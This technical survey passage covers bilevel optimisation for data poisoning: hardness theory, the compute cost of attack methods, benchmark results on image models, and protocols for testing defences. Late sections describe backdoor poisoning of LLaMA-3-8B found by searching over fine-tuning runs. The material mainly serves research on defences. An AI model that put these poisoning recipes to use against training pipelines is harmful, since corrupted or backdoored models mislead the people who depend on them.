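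The leader in the example minimises $w^3$, which equals $\sin x$ as a function of $x$ and is therefore smooth. If the leader minimised $w$ instead, the infinite slope would remain. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the leader's objective changes slowly enough near a fixed reference point for the follower's gradient to compensate. For $p = 4$, an ordinary squared validation loss in one parameter never satisfies this condition, because it changes at first or second order near any point and the condition allows only third order.

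The algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-5p+6}$ noisy evaluations of gradients and Hessian products, which gives $\epsilon^{-4}$ for $p = 2$ and $\epsilon^{-14}$ for $p = 4$. The experiments use data hypercleaning, in which the leader is a defender who weights the training examples, some of them mislabelled, so that the trained model does well on clean validation data. This is close to a defence against poisoning, but the bound does not cover neural networks, because their loss is neither uniformly nor strongly convex.

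### When the response jumps

Convexity of the follower's problem does not guarantee a unique or continuous best response. Suppose the leader chooses $x$ and the follower minimises $xw$ over $w$ between $-1$ and $1$. The follower chooses $w = -1$ when $x$ is positive and $w = 1$ when $x$ is negative. At $x = 0$, every $w$ is equally good.

If the leader minimises $x^2 + w$, its objective is $x^2 - 1$ for $x > 0$ and $x^2 + 1$ for $x < 0$. Gradient descent from $x = -1$ approaches zero from the left. At $x = -0.001$ the total gradient is only $-0.002$, so the algorithm meets its stopping criterion with a loss of about 1. At $x = 0.001$ the loss would be about $-1$.

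The best estimate can jump in the same way when the defender minimises absolute errors. If the clean values are $-1$ and 1, every estimate between them is equally good. Adding a distant poisoned value with even a tiny weight moves the best estimate to one end.

Chen and colleagues show that such jumps are the only way continuity can fail. Suppose the set of best responses is non-empty and compact (closed and bounded) for every $x$. If that set changes continuously with $x$, the leader's optimistic objective is continuous for every continuous $F$; otherwise, some continuous $F$ makes the objective discontinuous.

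Adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}w^2$ to the follower's loss removes the jump. The response becomes $-x/\beta$, clipped to the range from $-1$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, the response still moves from 1 to $-1$ as $x$ increases by only 0.02, so a leader has to take very small steps near $x = 0$.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* uses a more elaborate version of this repair, with a second regulariser that smooths terms such as the hinge loss. It allows the follower's problem to be convex with inequality constraints, so it covers an attacker who moves data points continuously to harm a linear SVM. As the regularisers shrink, any limit of the computed points is a stationary point of the original problem, provided that the follower's response is well behaved near that limit. The response may be ambiguous at earlier points. The guarantee doesn't include a convergence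 rate.

### How hard the problem is without such conditions

Even when the total gradient exists everywhere, a standard method may need too many steps to notice it. Chen and colleagues prove this for *zero-respecting* algorithms. Starting from zero, these change a variable only after some earlier gradient had a non-zero entry for it, a class that covers the usual implicit, unrolled and penalty methods. For any number $T$ of leader steps and $K$ follower steps per leader step, they construct a problem with these properties:

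- The leader has one variable $x$, and the follower has $q = 2TK$ variables.
- The follower's loss is a strictly convex quadratic that doesn't depend on $x$ and whose gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of movement.
- The leader's objective is smooth in the relevant region and, at the follower's best response, equals $(x+1)^2/2$.
- Every zero-respecting algorithm that starts with all variables at zero still has $x = 0$ after $T$ leader steps.

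The follower's loss is

$$g(y) = \tfrac18\left(y_1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt q}\right)^2 + \tfrac18\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}(y_{j+1} - y_j)^2$$

The variables form a chain, so each gradient step can activate at most one new variable. The leader's objective depends only on the second half of the chain, which the algorithm doesn't reach in time. The gradient computed for the leader at $x = 0$ is therefore 0, while the true total gradient is 1.

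This quadratic is strongly convex for any fixed $q$, but its smallest curvature shrinks as the chain grows, to about $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ when $T = K = 100$. The positive theorems' bounds become enormous at such a small curvature, so the result doesn't contradict them. Wu and colleagues cite the result as showing that bilevel optimisation with a general convex follower is "inherently intractable". That claim is too strong, because a single Newton step, which divides by the curvature, would solve this follower's problem exactly.

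Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove a hardness result that applies to any algorithm. When the objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and each of the follower's variables is confined to an interval, deciding whether the leader can achieve a value strictly below a given constant $c$ is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

When the answer to a problem in the class NP is yes, there is a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that every possible reply fails?" Even checking a proposed choice may be hard, because it means ruling out every reply. Most complexity theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problems are harder than anything in NP.

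The proof starts from a puzzle about sums. Given the numbers 1, 2 and 5, the leader must choose 3 or 4, and the follower tries to pick some of the numbers that add up to the leader's choice. The leader wins by choosing 4, because none of the numbers add up to it. With many large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to find a winning choice or even to check one. Poisoning has a similar structure, since measuring the exact damage from a proposed attack requires finding the best model for the poisoned data.

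Bolte and colleagues also characterise how irregular the leader's objective can become. Their statements use *semi-algebraic* functions, which are those that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, jumps included. They prove, for the optimistic version of the problem:

- If both objectives are polynomials and the follower has no constraints, every semi-algebraic function can arise as the leader's objective, including one that takes infinite values.
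- If the follower's variables stay within bounded intervals, the possible objectives are exactly the semi-algebraic functions that are lower semicontinuous and bounded on every bounded region. Lower semicontinuous means that at a jump, the function takes a value no higher than those it approaches from nearby.
- Requiring the follower's problem to be convex doesn't shrink this second class if its permitted set may be any compact, convex, semi-algebraic set.

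These are all worst-case results. They rule out a fast general method, unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong, but they don't show that a typical poisoning problem is this hard. A defender shouldn't rely on this hardness for protection, because an attacker can do damage without finding the best attack.

### Whether a solution exists

A neural network can meet the assumptions of one general theorem. If both objectives are continuous and the follower chooses from a compact set, the follower always has a best response. Bolte and colleagues derive from this that the leader's optimistic objective is lower semicontinuous. If the leader's permitted set is also compact, the leader has a best choice.

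When the attacker leads, the theorem covers images with bounded pixel values and a network with bounded weights and a continuous loss. The question is even simpler for label flips because the attacker has only finitely many options. But the theorem assumes the defender finds the global minimum of the training loss, and it doesn't show how to find the best attack.

The pessimistic version has no such guarantee. In the jump example, a leader who minimises $x^2 + w$ can get as close to $-1$ as desired by choosing a small positive $x$, but at $x = 0$ the worst response gives $+1$, so no choice is best. A defender who leads and prepares for the worst response may face the same problem, as in the filter game with its extra cleaning cost. This can't happen in a zero-sum game under the same conditions, because the follower's maximum is then the leader's loss, which changes continuously.

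### Converging to the wrong point

Local theorems apply when both sides are near a solution. In a local Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower's gradient is zero and its loss curves upwards, so its response is locally unique and smooth. The leader's total gradient, which includes the effect of the follower's response, is also zero, and the leader's objective curves upwards along that response. In plain gradient play, each side follows only its own direct gradient, so a stationary point requires the leader's direct gradient to be zero, rather than its total gradient.

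Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm...*, show the consequence in a game with two variables. The leader chooses $x$ to minimise

$$F = (x-1)^2 + 0.6xy + 0.15y^2$$

and the follower chooses $y$ to minimise

$$f = (y - 0.8x + 0.2x^3)^2 + 0.1y^4$$

Each of nine algorithms ran for 1,000 steps from each of 500 random starting points. A run succeeded if a combined measure of the follower's gradient and the leader's total gradient ended below 0.00001. Plain gradient descent ascent never succeeded. Three algorithms succeeded every time: Follow the Ridge, a method based on the implicit total gradient, and the paper's new algorithm. The new algorithm took a median of 26 steps, compared with 456 for the other two.

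Plain gradient play failed because it converged to the wrong point. Its error measure ended at 0.213 in a typical run, which is the leader's total gradient at about $x = 0.842$ and $y = 0.525$. Both direct gradients are zero there, so neither side moves, and a training log would show stable values just as it would at the Stackelberg equilibrium. That equilibrium is at about $x = 0.732$ and $y = 0.484$. The leader's loss in this game is 0.332 at the wrong point and 0.320 at the equilibrium, so it is about 4% higher at the wrong point.

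Three methods with more elaborate second-order updates for the leader succeeded in only 42% to 53% of runs. The failed runs may still have been approaching the equilibrium, since the methods' median errors were between 0.000009 and 0.000013, right at the threshold. With the step size of 0.0135, a damped Newton step removes about 1.35% of the remaining error, so roughly a millionth of the initial error is left after 1,000 steps. Somewhat longer runs or larger steps would probably have raised the success rates substantially.

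The perfect scores are also weak evidence about difficult problems. All starting values lie between $-1.5$ and 1.5, and in that range the leader's objective has a single valley. Another local equilibrium lies near $x = 2.4$, where the leader's loss is about 0.95, but no run started near it. A poisoning problem on a neural network has many valleys, and flat directions in the training loss violate the requirement for the follower's loss to curve upwards in every direction.

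### A follower who runs a training algorithm

For neural networks, *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues against the usual definition of the follower, because a real follower can't find the global minimum of a general non-convex loss and a leader shouldn't plan for one that does. The paper defines the follower's response as the output of a specified algorithm with a specified starting point and step sizes.

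The difference can be large. Suppose the defender's loss is $(w^2-1)^2 + xw$, the two-valley curve with a tilt $x$ that the attacker controls. The global minimum switches from the right-hand valley to the left-hand one as soon as $x$ becomes positive. But a defender who starts at $w = 1$ and takes small gradient steps stays in the right-hand valley until it disappears at $x \approx 1.54$. The trained model then jumps from $w \approx 0.58$ to $w \approx -1.15$. An attacker who assumes the defender always finds the global minimum would stop at a tiny tilt, which barely changes the trained model.

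Just before the valley disappears, its curvature approaches zero and the total gradient becomes unreliable. Other approaches to non-convex followers avoid this by assuming that, for every $x$, every stationary point has non-zero curvature in all directions. Jiang and colleagues show that this assumption is too strong. If a smooth loss has three such stationary points at one value of $x$ and only one at another value, some of them must merge or vanish in between, and a small change to the loss can't prevent this. But an arbitrarily small change can make the assumption hold for almost every $x$.

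They handle the remaining jumps by averaging the leader's objective over small random changes to $x$. The averaged objective is smooth, and its value and gradient approach the original ones wherever those are continuous. They bound the number of steps their algorithm takes to find an approximate stationary point of the averaged objective.

This describes an attack on a neural network better than the other theories do, since it models the defender as running a training procedure. But the proof uses a second-order training method for the follower, whereas networks usually train with noisy first-order steps from random starting values. The leader also has to estimate its gradient from random samples, and a poisoner may control thousands of pixels in each of many images. In Jiang and colleagues' neural-network experiment, the leader tuned only one number, the regularisation strength.

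## Computing cost and what it buys

A leader step can take as little computation as sorting a list or as much as several complete training runs. Most of the difference comes from how long the follower trains and how the leader calculates the effect of that training.

### The price of one leader step

Let $p$ be the number of model parameters, $n$ the number of training points, $b$ the number of points in a batch, and $d$ the number of values the attacker can adjust. For each leader step, the follower takes $T$ training steps. The unit of work is one gradient on one batch, which takes on the order of $bp$ operations in a fully connected network. A pass over the data set takes $n/b$ such gradients.

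Products with second derivatives take more computation. According to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as much computation as the backward pass itself. That is at most about as much as computing two gradients, since each gradient also requires a forward pass.

The table lists the work for one update of the poison when the attacker leads and can change the data continuously. $K$ is the number of conjugate gradient steps. A state is everything needed to resume training from a given step, namely the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps.

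| Method | Gradients | Second-derivative products | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear solve | $T+1$ | $p+1$, plus about $p^3$ operations | $p^2$ numbers |
| Conjugate gradients | $T+1$ | $K+1$ | a few vectors of $p$ numbers |
| Forward unrolling | $T+1$ | $dT$ | $dp$ numbers |
| Backward unrolling | $T+1$ | $T$ | $T$ states |
| Back-gradient | $2T+1$ | $T$ | about one state |
| Backward unrolling with recomputation | $T(1+\log_k T)+1$ | $T$ | $k\log_k T$ states |
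| First-order penalty | $3T+2$ | none | a second model |

The penalty method needs $3T$ gradients because it trains two models. One uses only the poisoned data and needs one gradient per step, while the other also uses the validation loss and needs two. The user chooses $k$, as explained below.

Suppose $T = 20$, $K = 10$ and each product takes as much computation as two gradients. Then conjugate gradients require the equivalent of 43 gradient computations, backward unrolling 61 and the penalty method 62. Memory and accuracy therefore matter more than speed in choosing among these three. If the products use the whole data set instead of a batch, the computation they require rises by a factor of $n/b$.

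Only forward unrolling becomes much slower as $d$ grows. But with any method, an attacker who creates poisoned points one at a time has to repeat the entire calculation for each point.

Memory is usually the first limit on backward unrolling. The computer needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of each training step, as well as the states. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) gives the memory for $T$ steps as $T(A + s)$ if the computer keeps everything, where $A$ is the size of one step's activations and $s$ the size of a state. Recomputing the activations one step at a time reduces this to $A + Ts$. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages alongside each parameter, so a state for a billion parameters takes 12 GB in single precision. The states for eight steps take 96 GB, more than the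 80 GB on the GPUs that Kemaev and colleagues used.

Changing the order in which the software differentiates reduced activation memory further. On transformers with 57 to 306 million parameters and two to eight training steps, it fell by about 75% in four fifths of the configurations, and the median running time fell by 12%. On transformers of up to 16 billion parameters, the memory saving reached 90% on GPUs. The memory percentages exclude the stored states, which still grow with $T$.

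### Kernel methods pay for pairs of points

With 20,000 training points, the kernel matrix has 400 million entries and takes 3.2 GB in double precision. It takes 80 GB for 100,000 points and 8 TB for a million.

FLORAL's label flips don't require a new matrix. With $\tilde y$ for the current labels and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the expensive part of the gradient is

$$\tilde Q\lambda = \tilde y \odot K(\tilde y \odot \lambda)$$

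where $K$ is the fixed matrix of similarities. The defender can compute $K$ once and change only the signs around it. With 20,000 points, each round takes 400 million multiplications, so 500 rounds take $2 \times 10^{11}$. Computing $K$ from 768 features per point takes about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$, if the software uses the fact that $K$ is symmetric.

Sorting and projecting the dual variables takes far less computation than the matrix product, so simulating the attack adds almost no computation to training an SVM with the same gradient steps. The gain on movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped was also small, at half a point.

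### A head-to-head comparison from 2022

The fullest comparison of damage and running time, by Lu and colleagues in 2022, used T4 and P100 GPUs, which were no longer new at the time. They split the MNIST training images into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for the attacker's validation set, added poison equal to 3% of the training data, and tested the retrained models on 10,000 clean images.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with hours of attack time in brackets. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

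| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips by a fixed rule | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
| Min-max (zero-sum) | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Min-max with a target model | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) |
| Total gradient | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

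On the convolutional network, the total gradient method took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 percentage points, which more than doubled the error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. The back-gradient method took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. The accuracy listed beside that last figure implies a drop of 0.11 points, but the difference doesn't affect the ranking.

Most of the difference in speed probably comes from how many points each attack creates at once. Three per cent of 42,000 is 1,260 points, so 2,153 hours is about 1.7 hours per point. The total gradient attack's generator produces all its points together, so its running time doesn't depend on the budget. The operation counts above would not predict a 29-fold gap between the two gradient calculations themselves.

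Flipping labels by a fixed rule required no optimisation, and on logistic regression it did more than half as much damage as the best attack. But the two neural networks lost at most 0.1 points, even when there were as many mislabelled images as clean ones.

CIFAR-10 was easier to poison. On a convolutional network with 69.44% clean accuracy, the total gradient attack took 42 hours and lowered accuracy by 4.29 points, while MetaPoison took 35 hours and lowered it by 1.13 points. On ResNet-18, a larger network with 94.95% clean accuracy, the total gradient attack took 162 hours and lowered accuracy by 5.54 points, while MetaPoison took 108 hours and lowered it by 2.05 points. The total gradient attack ran on eight GPUs in parallel, so 162 hours could mean almost 1,300 GPU-hours. MetaPoison was originally designed for targeted attacks, which may partly explain its weaker results.

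### What changing the game did to the attack

Lu and colleagues then varied the MNIST attack one choice at a time. The losses of accuracy, again in percentage points, were:

| Version | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Defender leads | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Zero-sum objective | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Cold start | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
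| Generator without pretraining | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The damage to the convolutional network fell by more than half when the defender led. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if the defender acts one step ahead. But they test by training a new model on the final poison, so no commitment by the defender carries over to the test. The experiment shows that an attacker who anticipates retraining produces stronger poison, but it doesn't measure what a defender would gain by committing to a defence.

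The zero-sum objective made the attack ineffective. The figures for the two neural networks are identical to those for the min-max attack in the earlier table, so they may not be independent evidence. The failure depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. In a separate experiment, the attacker used a zero-sum version of the method to alter all the CIFAR-10 training images. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 16.65%, and the attack took only 1.8 hours. When 20% of the images stayed clean, accuracy was 85.77%. A zero-sum objective can therefore work well for an attacker who controls all the training data, because the defender has no clean points to fit.

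The number of steps each player takes affects both the strength of the attack and the computation it requires. On the three-layer network, the attack caused a loss of 0.02 points if the simulated defender never retrained, 1.01 with one defender step per attacker step, and 1.50 with the standard 20. Taking 20 attacker steps per defender step instead raised the loss to 1.71 but required ten times as much computation. Taking 20 steps on both sides caused a loss of only 1.19, so more steps for both players don't reliably strengthen the attack.

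That tenfold increase also gives a rough estimate of how much computation the total gradient takes. If it takes as much as $c$ defender steps, then $20c + 1$ is ten times $20 + c$, so $c \approx 20$. In the standard setting, the attacker's single step therefore took about as much computation as all 20 of the defender's steps.

The cold start probably did worse because it gives the simulated defender only a few steps to respond to the poison, while a warm start lets the response build up over many rounds with the same amount of compute. The result supports using warm starts to find attacks when compute is limited, but it does not show how a cold start with full training would compare.

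Attackers can't necessarily save computing time by designing poison against a smaller model. Poison designed against logistic regression took about an hour to make, but it lowered the convolutional network's performance by only 0.27 points. Poison designed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's performance by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison designed for logistic regression. The attack therefore had not found the most damaging poison even for logistic regression, the simplest model.

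Four defences made little difference to the standard attack:

| Defence | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Remove the 3% of points with the highest loss | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Remove the 3% with the most influence on the model | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Sever: remove the 3% with the most unusual gradients | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
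| MaxUp: train on the worst of several random alterations | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues write that Sever significantly reduces the attack's effectiveness. Sever removed about a quarter of the damage to logistic regression but only 12% of the damage to each neural network. The filters also discarded an amount of data that matched the attacker's budget, which a real defender would not know. MaxUp's failure shows that a defence against evasion may not work against poisoning.

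### Gradients through a whole training run

By 2025, researchers could differentiate through thousands of training steps without storing the state at every step. Engstrom and colleagues divide the run into $k$ segments and save only the state at the start of each. To work backwards, they rerun the last segment, divide it the same way, and repeat until they have $k$ consecutive states in memory. They then differentiate through those steps, delete the states, and move to the preceding steps. Training has to be deterministic so that every rerun produces the same states.

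This takes about $k\log_k T$ stored states and the computation of $1+\log_k T$ training runs. For a run of 3,125 steps, $k = 5$ requires 25 stored states and the computation of six training runs, while $k = 56$ requires about 112 states and three runs. Storing every state would require more than 3,000.

Exact gradients are not always useful. In standard neural-network training, they were often infinite, and small changes to the data could change the result erratically. Engstrom and colleagues therefore altered the network, for example by replacing max pooling with average pooling and scaling down the final output. They chose settings by making a small change to the data, repeating it, and checking whether the effect kept the same direction. Each test takes three training runs.

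In one CIFAR-10 benchmark, the attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%), and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Gradient Cancelling, a 2023 attack by Lu and colleagues, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same conditions. The first attack's poison also lowered the accuracy of a standard network without the special alterations, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

The 14-point loss is not directly comparable with the 5.54 points on ResNet-18 in 2022. The newer attack used a different network, replaced images instead of adding them, and could change their labels, but it kept every pixel within the valid range. Engstrom and colleagues think Gradient Cancelling's originally reported effect was larger because it had no such limit. The 2022 attack had no explicit limit either, so it might also have done less damage with valid images.

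Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, still describes neural networks as much more robust than linear models to attacks on overall accuracy. The newer benchmark suggests that part of this apparent robustness came from weak attacks, so defences that looked sufficient against the 2022 methods may need retesting.

Engstrom and colleagues also selected training data for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, so each state was much smaller than the whole model. They measured the effect of adding an example at a single point, 150 steps before the end of training, so the gradient had to cover only those last 150 steps. Poison that appears throughout training affects every step, so this shortcut would miss most of its effect.

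### Bilevel training on language models

The largest models need methods that avoid second derivatives. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a first-order penalty method to Qwen-2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, using eight H100 GPUs. None of the earlier bilevel papers it lists used second derivatives on a model with more than 110 million parameters.

Memory is still tight. Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model take 128 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and Adam's running averages would add 512 GB in single precision. Together they would fill all 640 GB on the eight GPUs and leave no room for gradients or activations. Pan and colleagues avoid this by updating one randomly chosen block of each model at a time.

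Their leader is a kind of defender that weights each source of training data so that the trained model does well on a validation set. It has only one variable per source, and its gradient needs only the two models' losses on each source. In tests on mathematics problems, the learned weights beat uniform sampling and several other selection methods by 1–9%. The convergence proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which isn't true for language models.

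A smaller experiment with GPT-2 comes closer to poisoning. One source held 1,000 clean examples, and another held 9,000 whose answers were replaced with a full stop. The method gave almost no weight to the corrupted source. But the experimenters had already put the bad examples in their own source. If an attacker hides poison in an otherwise useful source, lowering the weight of the whole source enough to remove the poison also removes the useful data.

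*BLISS* (2025) and *BLADE* (2026) use bilevel methods to select data for language models, and *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns weights for groups of human-preference data. A survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), describes a method that uses less compute: researchers compare data mixtures on small models and apply the results to large ones. It cites evidence that mixtures rank similarly on small and large models, but that evidence concerns ordinary data. Poison made for logistic regression failed to harm larger networks, which is a reason to check that results transfer between models before relying on this method for security.

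When the attacker chooses among whole text examples, there may be no useful gradient to follow. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) instead search using a limited number of complete fine-tuning runs, typically a few hundred. In three backdoor benchmarks on LLaMA-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% across equally large sets of poisoned examples. Testing only a few random sets could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

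On average, their search did 30 percentage points better than the best methods that score each example separately. Separate scores don't account for examples that duplicate or strengthen each other's effect. FLORAL's simulated attacker also adds up separate scores, the dual variables, so it could have the same weakness. Backdoors in language models are too different from label flips in an SVM to show how serious that weakness would be for FLORAL.

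### Choosing a method

The limits below are rough guides for a defender who wants to simulate an attack, based on the memory and operation counts above.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with up to about 10,000 parameters, continuous changes to the data | Exact linear solve | A Hessian of up to 0.8 GB |
| Kernel SVM with up to about 50,000 points, flipped labels | FLORAL's rounds with a stored kernel matrix | Up to 20 GB for the matrix |
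| Neural network with up to tens of millions of parameters, tight budget | Conjugate gradients with a warm start | About 40 gradients per leader step |
| Neural network that trains in minutes, accuracy more important than cost | Full-run gradients with recomputation | Several training runs per leader step |
| Billions of parameters, continuous weights on data sources | First-order penalty | Two models in memory |
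| Billions of parameters, a choice among whole examples | Search with complete fine-tuning runs | Hundreds of runs |

If the leader has only one or two settings to choose, such as the strength of a filter, trying a range of values is often simpler. Those runs can be done in parallel, whereas gradient steps must be done in sequence. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using full-run gradients to tune a small number of training settings.

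For a larger problem, suppose one training run takes 3,125 steps and the defender has enough compute for 100 runs. A full-run gradient with $k = 5$ takes as much compute as about eight runs, six for training and reruns and two for the second-derivative products, so the defender can update the simulated attack 12 times. Conjugate gradients with 20 defender steps take about 43 gradient evaluations per update, which allows roughly 7,300 updates, but each one accounts for much less of the training run.

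No experiment described here compares low-compute updates with full-run gradients at equal compute. In Engstrom and colleagues' work on selecting image-and-text data, a few full-run updates were enough to beat earlier methods, so 12 such updates may be useful. A sensible way to use the 100 runs is to start with the low-compute updates, retrain from scratch periodically to measure the damage, and switch to full-run gradients if the predicted damage keeps rising while the measured damage does not.

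## Testing a defence trained this way

A defence trained against a simulated attacker will usually do well against that attacker. But a real attacker poisons the data before training starts and may use a method that the simulation didn't include. The checks below are in the order a tester would run them, and each tests for a different reason a weak defence can look strong.

### Retrain on the final poisoned data

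Once the attack is finished, the tester should save the poisoned data set, discard every model used to make it, and run the whole defence again from new random starting values. This catches results that depend on what a model retained from earlier versions of the data, as in the distillation experiment described above.

A defence includes its filters and the way its settings are chosen and its features are learned, so a test can't use features from a model trained on the clean labels, as FLORAL's movie-review experiment may have done.

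### Attack with knowledge of the defence

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks against poisoning four years before FLORAL. In each batch, each image becomes simulated poison with probability $s$, and the rest are targets. The simulated attacker slightly alters the poison images so that training on them would make the model misclassify the targets. The model then trains on both groups with their original labels. The attacker uses gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, but takes five steps per batch instead of the original 250.

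An attacker who designs poison on an ordinary model computes the wrong gradients for a defended one, and the attack fails for that reason alone. To avoid this, Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker a model trained with the same defence and settings. They also tried applying the defence's random alterations while optimising the poison, but this weakened the attack because the alterations obscured the gradient the attacker needed. A tester should therefore try several versions of an attack designed with knowledge of the defence and keep the strongest.

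The attacker may also use a different method from the one used in training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs place poisoned images close to the target image in the network's feature space.

| Attack, and what the defender retrains | No defence | Trained against the same attack | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, whole network from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
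| MetaPoison, whole network from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope, all layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs, last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected well against the other attacks. But each figure comes from about 20 trials, and an attack that never succeeds in 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attacks in the table are also all limited to small changes to each training pixel.

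Protection carried over less well when the attacker stamped a small patch on 5% of the training images. Without a defence, attacks using a noise patch succeeded 69.9% of the time and those using a Firefox logo 79.7%. Training on random noise patches cut these rates to 29.8% and 66.1%, so a tester who tried only the noise patch would have approved a defence that barely works against the logo. Training on patches cut from other images reduced both rates to about 26%. A more elaborate simulated attacker doesn't guarantee a better defence. Training on patches optimised to be as harmful as possible took about six hours instead of about 20 minutes, and left the rates at 62.7% and 79.9%.

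The designers of the defence ran all these tests themselves. An attack by someone trying to break it would be stronger evidence.

### Why a weak inner solver makes a defence look strong

When the attacker leads, the lower-level problem is the defender's training. If the attacker simulates too little of that training, it computes the wrong gradient and produces weak poison. The defended model then scores well because the attack is weak.

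In the earlier example with nine clean values and one poisoned value $x$, suppose $x$ must lie between 0 and 5 and the attack starts at 3. An attacker who simulates one training step lowers $x$ to 0, where the validation loss is 0.02, the same as without poison. An attacker who simulates two steps raises $x$ to 5, where the loss is 0.045. A tester who simulated only one step would therefore conclude that poisoning does no harm, although it can more than double the loss.

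The same thing happened on a real network, where Lu and colleagues' attack did almost no damage if the simulated defender never retrained.

When the defender leads, the lower level is the attack itself, and too few attack steps have the same effect. A simple safeguard is to keep doubling the number of inner steps until the damage, measured after full retraining, stops rising. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues simulated 140 to 500 training steps for logistic regression and 700 or 800 for small neural networks. They warn that too few steps give poor gradients, while too many can overfit the poison to the validation data, so the tester should measure the damage on separate test data.

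### Use several starting points and report the worst

In the original version of the example, where $x$ can range from $-5$ to 5, an attack that starts above 2 ends at the less harmful limit. A tester who runs only that attack would miss most of the danger. An average over several starts would also understate it, because a real attacker can try many starts and use the most harmful one.

The attacker can't choose the defender's random seed, so a fair test picks the most harmful poison from all the attack's starts, retrains the defence on it with several new seeds, and reports the average and the spread. Without the new seeds, the worst result may partly be due to bad luck in one training run.

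Carnerero-Cano and colleagues recommend restarts for the same reason. When they attacked neural networks, they also gave the simulated model new random parameters before each poison update, so that the poison wouldn't depend on one starting point.

### Compare with ordinary training, on the same features and with fresh settings

Comparing the defence with ordinary training on the same features shows whether the benefit comes from the features or from the final training. In one test, Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with their defence, then retrained only its last layer on poisoned data without the defence. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% when the last layer was also trained with the defence and 100% with no defence. Most of the protection was already in the features, and the difference between 20% and 10% is two trials out of 20. In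 FLORAL's movie-review experiment, an ordinary SVM trained on the same features also achieved almost all of the gain.

For a fair comparison, ordinary training should also have its settings tuned. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes a model less sensitive to individual training points. Earlier studies had found that it gave little protection against poisoning, but they chose its strength on clean data and kept it fixed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the defender choose the strength again under attack, using a small validation set $V$ that the attacker can see but not change.

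Their general formulation is a multiobjective bilevel problem. The upper level has two objectives, one for the defender, who chooses the log-strength $\rho$ of the penalty, and one for the attacker, who chooses the poison $P$:

$$\min_{\rho} \; L(V, w^*), \quad \max_{P} \; A(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \; L(D_P, w) + \frac{e^{\rho}}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the attacker's gain and $D_P$ is the training set after poisoned points have replaced some of the clean ones. In the experiments the attacker wants to raise the overall error, so $A(w^*)$ is $L(V, w^*)$ and the upper level becomes

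$$\min_{\rho} \max_{P} \; L(V, w^*(\rho, P))$$

The algorithm computes both total gradients by backward unrolling, then takes a projected gradient ascent step on the poison and a projected gradient descent step on $\rho$.

In the formula, the defender chooses $\rho$ before the attacker chooses $P$. A defender who retunes after the poison arrives moves second. If both sides optimise perfectly, moving second may lower the worst-case loss and cannot raise it. The algorithm updates both choices together and may stop at a local solution, so its results are not exact worst cases for either order.

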